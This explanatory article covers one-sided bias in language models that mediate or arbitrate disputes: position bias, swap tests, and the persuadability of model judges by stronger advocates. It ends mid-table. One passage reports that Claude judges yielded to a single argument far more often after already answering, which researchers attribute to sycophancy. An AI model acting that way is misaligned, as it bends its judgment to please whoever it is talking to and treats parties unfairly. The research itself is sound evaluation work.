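# One-sided bias in language models that mediate or arbitrate between two parties

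## Mediators, arbitrators and how a bias toward one side is detected

One-sided bias, or tilt, is a systematic advantage that one party in a dispute gets from something irrelevant to the merits, such as the order in which the parties speak or a party's name, nationality or sex. Human judges and mediators have long faced accusations of this bias. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face them too, because people can give a model both sides of a dispute and ask it either to help them settle or to judge who is right.

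The two requests match two older institutions, mediation and arbitration. A mediator is a third party who helps two disputants reach their own agreement and has no power to impose one. *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (Stulberg, 2012) quotes a standard definition by the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa, who describes the mediator as "an impartial outsider" helping negotiators toward a compromise. An arbitrator is a third party who hears both sides and issues a decision that the parties have agreed to accept. A disputant can therefore refuse a mediator's proposal but generally not an arbitrator's decision.

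Much of the research on models uses a simpler task than arbitration, in which an "LLM judge" chooses between two competing submissions. These are often two chatbot answers or two debate speeches, with no law to apply and no money at stake. The results are relevant to arbitration because both tasks involve weighing two competing sides, but a model's tendencies in grading chatbot answers may not carry over to a contract dispute.

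### Where a tilt shows

In an invented dispute, a decorator claims $2,000 for painting a flat, and the customer refuses to pay because the paint has begun to peel. An arbitrator ends such a dispute with an award, so an arbitrator's bias shows in who wins and how much they receive. An observer with a hundred awards can count how often each side wins.

A mediator issues no award, so bias has to be detected in the mediator's conduct. The mediator's summary may state the decorator's account as fact ("he finished in May") and the customer's as opinion ("she feels that he rushed"). The mediator may press the customer for photographs and ask the decorator for nothing. The mediator may first propose $1,700, close to the decorator's figure, and both sides will then bargain around that number. A mediator who proposes terms before the customer has answered the invoice also cuts her case short. She can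 still refuse the terms, but if she signs, the record will show a settlement that both parties accepted, with little sign of how the mediator influenced it.

Ruling for one side does not prove that an arbitrator is biased. If every photograph shows peeling paint, an arbitrator is right to find for the customer. Likewise, an arbitrator who rules for tenants in 70 disputes out of 100 may be biased toward tenants, or may have heard 70 tenants with good cases. The total is equally consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, an investigator needs either disputes with a known right answer or a comparison in which the merits stay the same while something irrelevant changes.

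Deciding what counts as irrelevant takes judgment. The order of two statements never bears on who owes what. A party's country usually does not either, but it can when it determines which law applies. Skill in argument is harder to classify because it includes both finding the right precedent, which gives the decision-maker a reason, and writing well, which does not. Most submissions mix the two. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) give models arguments from more and less convincing advocates to see how far decisions depend on the law and the facts, and how far on the advocate.

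### The first story in human mediation

Researchers were looking for tilt in mediation well before language models existed. Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, worked from tapes of more than 30 sessions at community mediation programs in western Massachusetts and from interviews with 15 mediators. Their method was discourse analysis, the close study of how people build positions for themselves and for each other in talk. They started from the assumption that neutrality is not an attribute of the mediator, and so looked for it in the conversation, chiefly in the way a session handles the stories that the parties tell. The 1991 article draws mainly on the interviews, in which mediators explained neutrality through ideas that the two researchers grouped under justice, power and ideology. (No mediator used the word "ideology"; they talked about hidden agendas and interests.)

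In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb (1997) analyzed 30 sessions from the project. They covered 13 family conflicts, 4 school conflicts, and 13 disputes between neighbors or between consumers and businesses. The courts had referred nearly all of these cases. In 24 sessions, the parties reached an agreement before the session ended.

*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) summarizes the argument that the party who speaks first sets the moral terms of the dispute by telling a story in which she is in the right and her opponent is in the wrong. According to this argument, the mediator then organizes the discussion around the issues in that story and unintentionally confirms it as the frame for everything that follows. Unless the mediator helps the second party build an alternative account, that party is left answering questions that the first party chose. *Power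 and Narrative in Groups and Meetings* (Guinee, 2018), a facilitator's digest of the research, states the argument more strongly, saying that the first story tends to "colonize" the later ones and that the outcome is generally tied to it.

Cobb and Rifkin report that the second speaker simply refuted or denied what the first had said in 24 of 30 sessions, which gives the argument some support. They infer that, if their data are reliable, one of the two speakers often never establishes a legitimate position of their own. However, the figure counts how second speakers responded and doesn't measure who got the better terms. The denials could also be explained by who brought the complaint. When that person speaks first, the other party has an accusation to answer, and would probably deny it regardless of the speaking order.

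A later survey, *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard, 2019), questioned parties and mediators from 35 real sessions at community mediation centers. The parties overwhelmingly rated their mediators as neutral, and neither speaking order nor talking time correlated significantly with how equally they thought the mediator had treated them. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that second speakers commonly leave feeling wronged. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding outright, because the way a dispute is framed can put a party at a disadvantage without the party noticing. The sample was also small, and the researchers warn that the sessions may not be typical.

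### A complaint on videotape

Disputants who suspect a mediator of bias rarely say so during the hearing. Garcia and colleagues happened to record an exception in one of thirty sessions they videotaped. The mediator was an experienced professional at a city-run center in the American Midwest. Sheila, the plaintiff, said she had lent her co-worker Doreen $250 and a CD player, and that Doreen had returned neither. She offered an audiotape of a phone call in which, she said, Doreen's boyfriend admitted the couple still had the player. Doreen replied that she had never borrowed the money and did not have the player, and that Sheila was using the claim to stay in contact with her.

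The mediator first told Sheila there was no need to hear the tape. When the mediator later said Sheila was welcome to play it, Doreen objected and accused her of bias. Doreen said the mediator had remarked more than once on how stressful this must be for Sheila, but never on the strain on Doreen, and that Sheila had got two turns to talk. The mediator denied taking sides and said nobody had accused her of that before. The exchange became an argument, and the mediator ended the hearing.

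The researchers transcribed the tape and compared how the mediator treated each woman. She opened with Sheila by asking, "What's been going on?", but offered Doreen a chance to respond to Sheila and to tell what happened "as she sees it". While Sheila talked, the mediator prompted her briefly and steered her back when she strayed. Her questions to Doreen tended to test Doreen's account against Sheila's, and at one point she reminded Doreen that Sheila had something on a tape. After summing up Sheila's story, she immediately asked for receipts for the CD player, which could sound as if she had already accepted the claim and moved on to its value. She summed up Doreen's story with "so you're saying", which the researchers read as a sign of doubt. She let Sheila finish her turn by adding anything she liked, but limited Doreen to anything "new". The mediator told Sheila that it must be frustrating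 and asked whether she missed the friendship. When Doreen spoke of her five children, three grandchildren and the stress she was under, the mediator told her that she was repeating herself.

Garcia and colleagues attribute most of this to the mediator's wish to help. At the start, Sheila fidgeted, avoided eye contact and then spoke in a flat, mechanical voice, while Doreen was attentive and fluent. The mediator seems to have supported the party who looked weaker. Mediators call this empowerment, and they seldom say they are doing it, so the stronger party sees only the unequal treatment. Garcia and colleagues explain why Doreen perceived bias but deliberately leave open whether the mediator was biased.

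It also doesn't recommend identical treatment, since a halting speaker and a fluent one need different help. Other writers on mediation have disagreed about this for decades. *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation* (Feer, 1992) disputes the assumption by Rifkin, Millen and Cobb that neutrality includes "equidistance", an equal distance from both parties. *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* (Mulcahy, 2001) uses a study of community mediation to argue that a standard of neutrality could make existing inequalities worse. If unequal help is sometimes fair, counting questions and kind words is not enough to show bias. The investigator also has to know why the mediator helped one side more, which can't be determined in this hearing. Sheila spoke first, was the plaintiff, seemed to be the one struggling, and had brought a tape. Any of these could explain the mediator's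 conduct, and nobody could rerun the hearing with Doreen going first.

### The swap test

The swap test checks for bias by running the same dispute twice with one feature of the parties exchanged, such as order, name, gender or country, and comparing the results. The test does not need an agreed right answer, because the merits are the same in both runs. A human mediator would remember the first hearing, but a language model can consider the dispute afresh if the experimenter opens a new session for each run, so that the model sees no text from the first.

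To test whether the order of the parties affects the verdict, the experimenter fixes the wording of a dispute, with one statement from party A and one from party B, and asks the model to name a winner with A's statement first. She then asks again in a new session, with B's statement first and every other word unchanged. If the model has to pick one side each time, every dispute falls into one of four groups. The table shows these groups, with invented results for two models that each decided 100 disputes in both orders.

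| Group | Winner when A is first | Winner when B is first | Decisions for the first-listed party | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A wins twice | A | A | 1 of 2 | 35 | 35 |
| Party B wins twice | B | B | 1 of 2 | 25 | 25 |
| First-listed party wins twice (f) | A | B | 2 of 2 | 20 | 38 |
| Second-listed party wins twice (s) | B | A | 0 of 2 | 20 | 2 |

Let f and s stand for the shares of disputes in the last two groups. In those disputes the winner changes when the order does, so the flip rate, the share of disputes in which the winner changes when the order of the parties is reversed, is their sum:

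flip rate = f + s

Both models have a flip rate of 40%. Judged by that number alone they are equally bad.

The first-position share is the share of all decisions, pooled over both orders, that go to the party listed first. Each stable dispute contributes one such decision out of two, because the winner is first in one run and second in the other. Each dispute in group f contributes two out of two, and each in group s contributes none. The stable disputes make up 1 − f − s of the total, so the first-position share is (1 − f − s)/2 + f, which simplifies to:

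first-position share = 1/2 + (f − s)/2

That gives 50% for model X and 1/2 + (0.38 − 0.02)/2, or 68%, for model Y. Counting decisions gives the same result for Y, since 60 from the stable disputes and 76 from group f make 136 of its 200 decisions.

X is unstable because the order of the statements changes its result in 40 disputes out of 100, but the order helps the first party as often as it hurts. Y is tilted because a party wins 68% of the time when listed first and 32% when listed second. The difference between these two rates always equals f − s. Here it is 36 percentage points, which is the average advantage of being listed first. A consistent preference for whichever party is listed first, or for whichever is listed second, is called position bias.

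The flip rate limits how large the tilt can be. If 40% of disputes flip, the first-position share can range from 30% (all flips favor the second party) to 70% (all favor the first). Chance alone will also make f and s differ slightly. If each of 40 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split of 23 to 17 would be unremarkable, but a split at least as uneven as 38 to 2 would occur less than once in 500 million tries.

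Researchers have measured flips in many models, but not always in the same way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of LLM judges, reports "consistency", the percentage of cases in which the judge gives the same result after the swap. When ties aren't allowed, consistency is 100% minus the flip rate, so X and Y would both score 60%. Only the direction of the flips would show that one of them favors a side and the other doesn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes position bias through accuracy, which can change sharply when the two answers are swapped.

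A mediator does not pick a winner, so the four groups do not apply, but the pairing still works. Suppose the model proposes that the customer pay $1,300 when the decorator's statement comes first and $1,000 when it comes second. The $300 difference is the effect of order in that dispute, and its average over many disputes serves the same purpose as f − s. An experimenter can use the same method to compare the number of challenging questions put to each party or the share of the summary given to each account. Live conversation is harder to test because the two runs diverge after the first reply, and the model is soon mediating two different exchanges. One solution is to freeze a transcript at a chosen point and compare only the mediator's next message.

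### Changing one feature at a time

Reversing the order of the parties reveals little besides position bias. A model that always finds for the man, for example, picks him whether he comes first or second, so every dispute counts as stable. Its flip rate is zero and its first-position share is exactly 50%, which are perfect scores even though the model is grossly biased. To detect this bias, the experimenter has to keep the order fixed and swap the parties' names.

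If the prompt always calls the first statement "Party A", a bias toward the letter A and a bias toward the first position produce the same results. Testing each side under each letter, with A first and with B first, separates the two biases.

Role is whether a party is the claimant or the respondent. Claimants often speak first, as Sheila did, so a collection of disputes in their natural order mixes the advantage of speaking first with any effect of being the accuser. Printing the respondent's statement first separates the two. Unlike position, role can legitimately matter. The claimant commonly carries the burden of proof, so the respondent should win when the evidence is evenly balanced, and a model that leans toward respondents in close cases may be applying the law. An experimenter cannot simply swap the roles, because making the decorator the respondent would require a different claim,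 perhaps the customer's demand for the return of a deposit, with different merits. She can instead keep the roles and swap the people, so that Anna painted Ben's flat in one version and Ben painted Anna's in the other.

Bias can also come from the content of the statements. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalog of biases in LLM judges, lists a preference for longer text and a susceptibility to authoritative references separately from position bias. Length and references stay with a party's statement when the order changes, so a model that favors long statements will pick the longer one in either position, and its verdict will look like a firm view of the merits. The test for this bias is to lengthen one side's statement without adding a fact or an argument and see whether the winner changes.

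Changing two features at once can hide the effects of both. Suppose a model favors the first-listed party and, equally strongly, men. In one version of a dispute, Anna is the claimant and is listed first, and Ben is the respondent. In the other, the experimenter swaps the names and reverses the order, so Anna is the respondent but is still listed first. In both versions, the model favors Anna because she is listed first and Ben because he is a man, so the two biases cancel. If the merits favor one role, that role wins both times, and the test shows no bias. Testing every combination of order, label and name would instead take eight prompts per dispute, or 800 for a set of 100.

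### Running the unchanged prompt again

Even in a well-built swap test, noise can look like an effect of order, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew up 500 questions from real legal cases, each with two parties, a set of facts, competing arguments and the question of who should prevail. They put each question several times, in identical form, to leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero. The models still sometimes changed which party they named as the winner from one run to the next.

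An experimenter who only reverses the order of the parties can record flipped verdicts even when order has no influence on the model. If the model finds for party A with probability p in either order, and its runs are independent, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because the model can pick A and then B, or B and then A. The expected flip rate is therefore 18% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5.

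The control is to rerun the same prompt unchanged and measure how often the winner differs. If unchanged repeats disagree in 18% of disputes and reversed orders also disagree in 18%, reversing the order has added no disagreement. This noise inflates f and s equally on average, so it raises the flip rate without creating a false lean toward first place. It can also weaken a real lean, because a model that often answers at random decides fewer disputes by its preference.

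Repeating the same prompt also shows why a model like X changes its verdicts. If about 40% of its verdicts change on unchanged repeats, X is erratic and the order of the parties is not the cause. If unchanged repeats almost always agree, order is deciding those 40 disputes. It favors the party heard first in half of them and the party heard second in the other half, so the effects cancel in the total. Running each dispute several times in each order will show which ones are affected. For example, the decorator might win nine times out of ten when his statement comes first and twice out of ten when it comes second, while in another dispute the party heard second has the advantage.

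## Twenty models judging between a stronger and a weaker advocate

The two sides of a dispute seldom argue equally well. One party may have a lawyer, more time or a better command of the language, and can win by arguing better even with the weaker case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis measured how much this matters when a language model decides. They gave 20 model configurations the same legal disputes, argued by four advocates of differing skill, and counted how often each advocate won.

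Suttle and Lillis needed hard disputes, because a skilled advocate should make little difference to a case with one clear answer. They chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, a sign that competent lawyers could side with either party. Five came from the US federal courts of appeals, by way of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Supreme Court of Ireland. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

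The advocates were four language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Preliminary tests had suggested that some were more persuasive than others. Each wrote arguments for both parties in every case and was told to make the strongest honest argument it could in 300 words or fewer. For half of the arguments, the advocate saw only the facts and the central legal question. For the other half, it also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. Each advocate wrote five arguments for each side of a case in each condition, which came to 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 in total.

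For each trial, the researchers picked a case at random and drew one argument for each party, each from a different advocate. Every judge received the same prompt, with instructions to decide as a court in that country would and to end with the winner's name. The judges ranged from leading commercial models of late 2025 to small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most models served as judges twice, once with more and once with less "reasoning", the working that a model writes out before it answers. The judges made about 24,000 decisions, and the researchers discarded 35 that named no clear winner.

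The advocates were assigned to the parties at random, so each had the easier side of a case about as often as the harder one. A judge that ignored the arguments would therefore have given each advocate about half of the wins.

### From wins to persuadability

Persuadability is the departure from that even split. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m1 and m2 of them, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's pairwise persuadability as:

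pairwise persuadability = |m1 − m2| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Because m1 and m2 add up to n, the more successful advocate's win rate is 50% plus the score. The score therefore ranges from 0, when each advocate wins half the trials, to 0.5, when one advocate wins them all.

Four advocates make six pairs. Population persuadability is the sum of |m1 − m2| across all six pairs, divided by twice the total number of trials. This gives the average departure from an even split. Here too, adding 50% turns the score into a win rate.

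If the two advocates changed places, the party that gained the stronger one would raise its chance of winning by twice the score, on average. At a score of 0.4052, the highest in the study, the stronger advocate wins about 90% of the time and the weaker about 10%, and the swap would raise the party's chance by 81 percentage points. At a score of 0.1, the rise would be 20 points.

Neither measure can fall to zero in practice, because both count every difference as positive, including those due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would still have a population score of about 0.04. The lowest scores in the study are roughly twice that, so they slightly overstate the advocates' real influence.

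### Large and small models

All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Their population scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.2008, so the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pair, scores ranged from 0.1311 to 0.4052, or win rates of 63% to just over 90%. That pair was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, with GPT-5.1 winning more often. The choice of advocate usually mattered least between Claude and Gemini, which were closely matched.

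The large commercial models were among the harder ones to sway. When GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro judged, the stronger advocate won 60% to 63% of the time on average, and 66% to 79% in the most lopsided pair. The average was higher with two large open-weight models, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-32B, at 64% to 70%. DeepSeek's chat version produced the 90% figure.

Small models had both the highest population score (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning) and the lowest (GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning). Qwen3-8B appeared less persuadable than Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. More reasoning lowered the scores of the large commercial models in five of six comparisons and often raised those of smaller models, but only one of these differences was statistically significant.

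A low score does not necessarily indicate good judgment, since the lowest in the study came from GPT-5 nano, a small model running with almost no reasoning.

### Firm judgment or inability to tell arguments apart

A low score has two possible causes. The judge may decide from the facts, regardless of which advocate argues for which party. Each advocate then wins about half the time, because each represents the party the judge favors in half of the cases. Or the judge may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and pick more or less at random, which also splits the wins about evenly.

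If a judge has its own view of a case, it should find for the same party in most trials, whichever advocate represents that party. When the advocates had seen only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning had a statistically significant preference for one party in 13 of the 15 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. But this pattern held only loosely across all 20 judges, so Suttle and Lillis ran a second experiment that removed the competition between advocates.

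The researchers first asked each judge to decide a case from the facts and the legal question alone. They then gave it one argument for the opposite result, written by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, and checked whether the verdict changed. In one version, the judge saw the argument in a new prompt that left out its earlier answer. In the other, the argument came as a reply to that answer in the same conversation. Because each judge saw only one argument, it could change its verdict by yielding to that argument, without comparing it to another.

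The table shows the results for ten of the judges alongside those from the main experiment. The win rates come from the trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up, so Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced it.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, average of all pairs | Win rate in the most lopsided pair | Verdicts changed by one argument, fresh prompt | Verdicts changed by one argument, same conversation |
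|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat | 69% | 90% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 70% | 82% | 93% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 62% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
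| Mistral Small | 62% | 72% | 75% | 90% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5.1 and Magistral Small had almost identical results in the main experiment, but when given a single argument in a fresh prompt, GPT-5.1 changed 17% of its verdicts and Magistral changed 86%. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the large commercial models score low at least partly because of their own views. The smallest models seem to be swayed by almost any argument, so two opposing arguments cancel out and the verdict becomes close to random. DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B were also easily swayed by a single argument, but when given two opposing arguments, they sided with the stronger advocate far more consistently.

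Some of the changed verdicts are noise. With no arguments at all, GPT-5 nano returned its more common verdict in 72% of trials, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree at most about 40% of the time. That could account for at most half of its 82%.

Resistance to a single argument can also be a fault. Appellate judges had disagreed on these cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, changed only 7% of its verdicts when it read the best available advocate for the other side. The number of changed verdicts doesn't show whether the model weighed the arguments and rightly found them insufficient, or would have kept its verdicts whatever the arguments were.

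All four Claude configurations became much easier to sway once they had already given an answer, by 31 to 59 percentage points. The GPT models became harder to sway, as Suttle and Lillis had expected all the models to. The researchers attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the person they are talking to. Two competing submissions largely neutralize it, because the model has no single user to please. It could return if an arbitration service let the losing party reply to a draft decision in the same conversation while the satisfied winner stayed silent.

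### Substance or style

Suttle and Lillis tried several ways of telling how much of an advocate's success came from legal substance and how much from style.

The most direct approach was to give advocates the arguments from the real case. Leading lawyers had made most of these arguments, which had convinced judges on both sides of the split, so they probably include the best points available. If GPT-4o loses because it misses good points, supplying them should close the gap, but it barely did. Population persuadability was lower in 14 of the 20 configurations, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In DeepSeek chat's most lopsided pair, the stronger advocate won about 90% of the time whether or not the advocates had seen the real arguments.

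The researchers then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy given the real arguments. Each model did this before four judges, for eight comparisons in total. The informed copy won more often in all eight, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only the highest, for GPT-4o before DeepSeek's chat model, was statistically significant by itself. If the comparisons were independent, eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about once in 256 tries, but they used the same 15 cases, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The extra information helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1 before every judge, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had more to learn from it. Legal substance therefore has some effect, but missing points explain little of the gap between the advocates.

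A comparison between countries gives some further evidence that the models respond to the substance of legal arguments. Models have probably seen more American law than Irish law in training, so they should be better at recognizing a good legal argument in an American case. If they respond to legal quality, the choice of advocate should matter more in the US cases than in the Irish ones, and it did in 34 of 40 comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged with more reasoning and the advocates had only the facts, the stronger advocate won about 70% of the US trials and 57% of the Irish ones. But the differences among the three jurisdictions were significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons, and five cases per country are too few to rule out that the American cases happened to leave more room for argument.

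The strongest and weakest advocates also differed in the kinds of legal argument they relied on. GPT-5.1 based its main argument on the wording of the law in 35% of its submissions and on the law's purpose in 36%. GPT-4o relied on wording in 14% and on purpose in 66%. Across all judges, submissions that relied mainly on wording won more often. That could mean arguments from wording are more convincing, or that advocates turn to purpose when the wording is against them. The second explanation can't account for the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, since both argued both sides of the same cases.

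For a human comparison, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same party in the same case, and chose the argument in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Like the model judges, both graduates preferred GPT-5.1 most often, one in 66% of its comparisons and the other in 59%. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 last.

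Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that the models respond to features the graduates did not consider important. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.116, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o won 44% of its comparisons with one graduate and 49% with the other, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The two graduates had similar training but agreed so little that their judgments don't provide a settled human ranking to compare the models with.

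The effect of the number of arguments in a submission varied by judge. The advocate who made more arguments won more often with 15 of the 20 judges, but the effect was statistically significant for only eight. Of those, all four Qwen configurations and GPT-5 nano with medium reasoning favored the advocate with more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro configurations and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning favored the one with fewer. The win rate of the advocate with more arguments ranged from 43% with Gemini 3 Pro to 59% with Qwen3-8B. The argument counts are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them, and when two research assistants counted the arguments in a sample of 50 submissions, they agreed with each other on only one.

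LLM judges that grade chatbot answers are similarly split over length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had judges compare answers with padded versions of the same answers. Three of the judges, including a Llama model, preferred the padded versions, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the researchers instead cut an answer short, every judge usually chose the full version. Writing more therefore won't reliably help a party, and a result for one model may not apply to another.

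### How much persuasion is too much

A decision-maker is supposed to respond to argument. Courts hear both sides partly for fairness and partly because a judge who has heard both is more likely to be right. If nothing a party said could change the result, the hearing would be a formality. On this view, a judge that finds for the better-argued side is working as intended, and calling persuadability a bias would penalize models for responding to arguments as they should.

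Suttle and Lillis accept most of this, but reply that a judge must be open to persuasion without being unduly persuadable. The parties' arguments should inform the decision, but the judge still has to make it. A judge who always sides with the most convincing advocate leaves the decision to whoever can hire that advocate. Suttle and Lillis do not name a correct score. They write that whether advocates have too much influence is ultimately a political question about what people expect of a justice system and how it should treat those less able to argue for themselves.

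The random assignment strengthens their reply. GPT-5.1 argued for both parties in the same disputes, so it did not win because it had the better side. When one advocate wins 90% of the time under those conditions, most of the cases would have come out the other way if the parties had swapped advocates. Even if each verdict followed the better argument, the result would still depend more on the choice of advocate than on the facts and the law.

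Two things limit this as a criticism of models. First, argument ought to matter most in hard cases, and the effect would probably be smaller in a routine dispute over an unpaid invoice. Second, nobody has put the same pairs of arguments before senior judges, so a 60% or even a 90% win rate for the stronger advocate could be better or worse than what a litigant would face in court. Suttle and Lillis list that comparison as future work.

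### When the writer is a person

All four advocates in the experiment were language models that write fluent, organized English, and all had the same word limit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o therefore differ much less than a law firm and a tenant who types her complaint on a phone. Two human parties could also differ in ways that these models do not.

One possible difference is that models favor text written by models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested this in *AI AI Bias* (2024) by showing models two descriptions of the same product, one from a real listing and one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in both orders. GPT-4 recommended the item with the GPT-4 description 87% to 88% of the time. Human research assistants, who did not know which description was which, chose the GPT-4 one 28% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific abstracts, where GPT-4 chose the GPT-4 version 77% of the time and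 the assistants chose it 60% of the time. These models are old, the human sample was small, and choosing a product differs from deciding a dispute. But if the preference carries over to disputes, a party who writes her own statement would be at a disadvantage against one who has a chatbot write it.

A chatbot's polish does not seem to help in human courts. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints by people who represented themselves in US federal civil cases. Complaints that appeared to be AI-written contained more citations and looked more formal, but they fared worse. This is likely because federal courts look for plausible facts rather than legal formality, and chatbots are better at supplying the formality. Chatbots may also encourage people to file weaker claims by making drafting easier, in which case the worse results would come from the claims rather than the writing.

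People who write without a lawyer or a chatbot have problems that none of the model advocates had. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a survey in which US federal judges and court clerks described filings that were hard to read, left out important information or buried the main facts in a confusing story. It also describes an experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022), who had lay people and trained lawyers draft claims from the same facts in a mock online court. Retired judges rated the claims without knowing who had written each one, and they rated the lay claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions.

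A direct test would give a model such paired claims, each against the same defense, and compare the verdicts. Searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no such experiment, and none in which a model decided between two human parties and one of them wrote less fluently, in a dialect or as a non-native speaker.

The closest test involves a single complainant. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) took American consumers' complaints about financial companies and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, which varied the writer's apparent age, education, social class and type of home area. The models were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Jev, a system that gives probabilities instead of a written answer, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

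On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, writing in an older, college-educated or higher-class style brought slightly more generous remedies. The largest group difference in the rate of monetary awards was 0.47 percentage points, between the college-educated and high-school styles with GPT-4o mini. Since that model awarded money in fewer than 9% of cases, the high-school style received money about 5% less often in relative terms. Changes to the facts mattered far more. The difference between a complaint strengthened with a documented bank error and one weakened by shifting the blame to the writer was at least 49 times the largest style effect.

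Individual complainants faced more uncertainty than the group averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Most of this variation was not tied to age, education or class, so it is more like the instability of model X, the erratic judge in the invented example, than one-sided bias. Some of it may have occurred because rewriting the complaints changed their facts. Two outside models checked a sample of the rewrites. One found changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them, and the other found such changes in 11.7%.

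The small group differences Priest found might not stay small when a model judges two parties together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version that expressed the same intent. Three models rated the tweets for 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. Even when the models were given one tweet at a time, they rated the standard version more favorably, with a moderate gap on how articulate it seemed. When they were given both versions together, the gap widened on most traits. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half.

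Arbitration always involves comparing two parties, so a test that shows the model one party at a time could understate the penalty for writing in a dialect. It is uncertain whether the ratings would carry over to verdicts, though, because a model, like a human arbitrator, could rate one party as less articulate and still find that the other owes the money. In addition, some other Llama versions did not show the same increase in the side-by-side test.

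Non-native writers face a similar penalty in ratings. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated emails by learners of Japanese lower than native speakers' rewritings of the same emails, for competence and warmth as well as fluency. The models had no information about who wrote each email. Native Japanese speakers' ratings showed the same pattern, somewhat more strongly.

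The evidence is less consistent when the two sides write in different languages, as they might in an international dispute. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that LLM judges favor answers in widely used languages when comparing answers in different languages. Models tend to prefer text they can easily predict, but this explained only part of the effect. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested four judges on English and Chinese answers that were translations of each other. The judges called most pairs a tie, but otherwise picked the Chinese answer more often.

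## What happens when the order of the parties is reversed

A party may gain an advantage from its place in the prompt as well as from arguing better. To measure this, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1, using the same 20 judge configurations but reversing the order of the parties and their arguments. They chose this pair because it was usually the most unequal. Order is least likely to change a result when one argument is clearly better, so any effect here would probably be larger between evenly matched advocates.

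Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for the large commercial models, 16% to 26% for the large open-weight models and 22% to 58% for the small ones. Judges with more reasoning changed the winner more often than their counterparts with less in seven of the ten comparisons, though most of the differences were small.

The flip rates and first-position shares in the table come from Suttle and Lillis. Their percentages correspond to about 116 trials per judge, each run in both orders. With that count, the formulas for f and s give the number of flips in each direction. The last column estimates the highest flip rate that noise alone could produce.

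| Judge | Flip rate | First-position share | First-listed party won both runs | Second-listed party won both runs | Highest flip rate from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18.1% | 43.5% | 3 | 18 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, less reasoning | 16.4% | 45.3% | 4 | 15 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8 | 5 | 14.7% |
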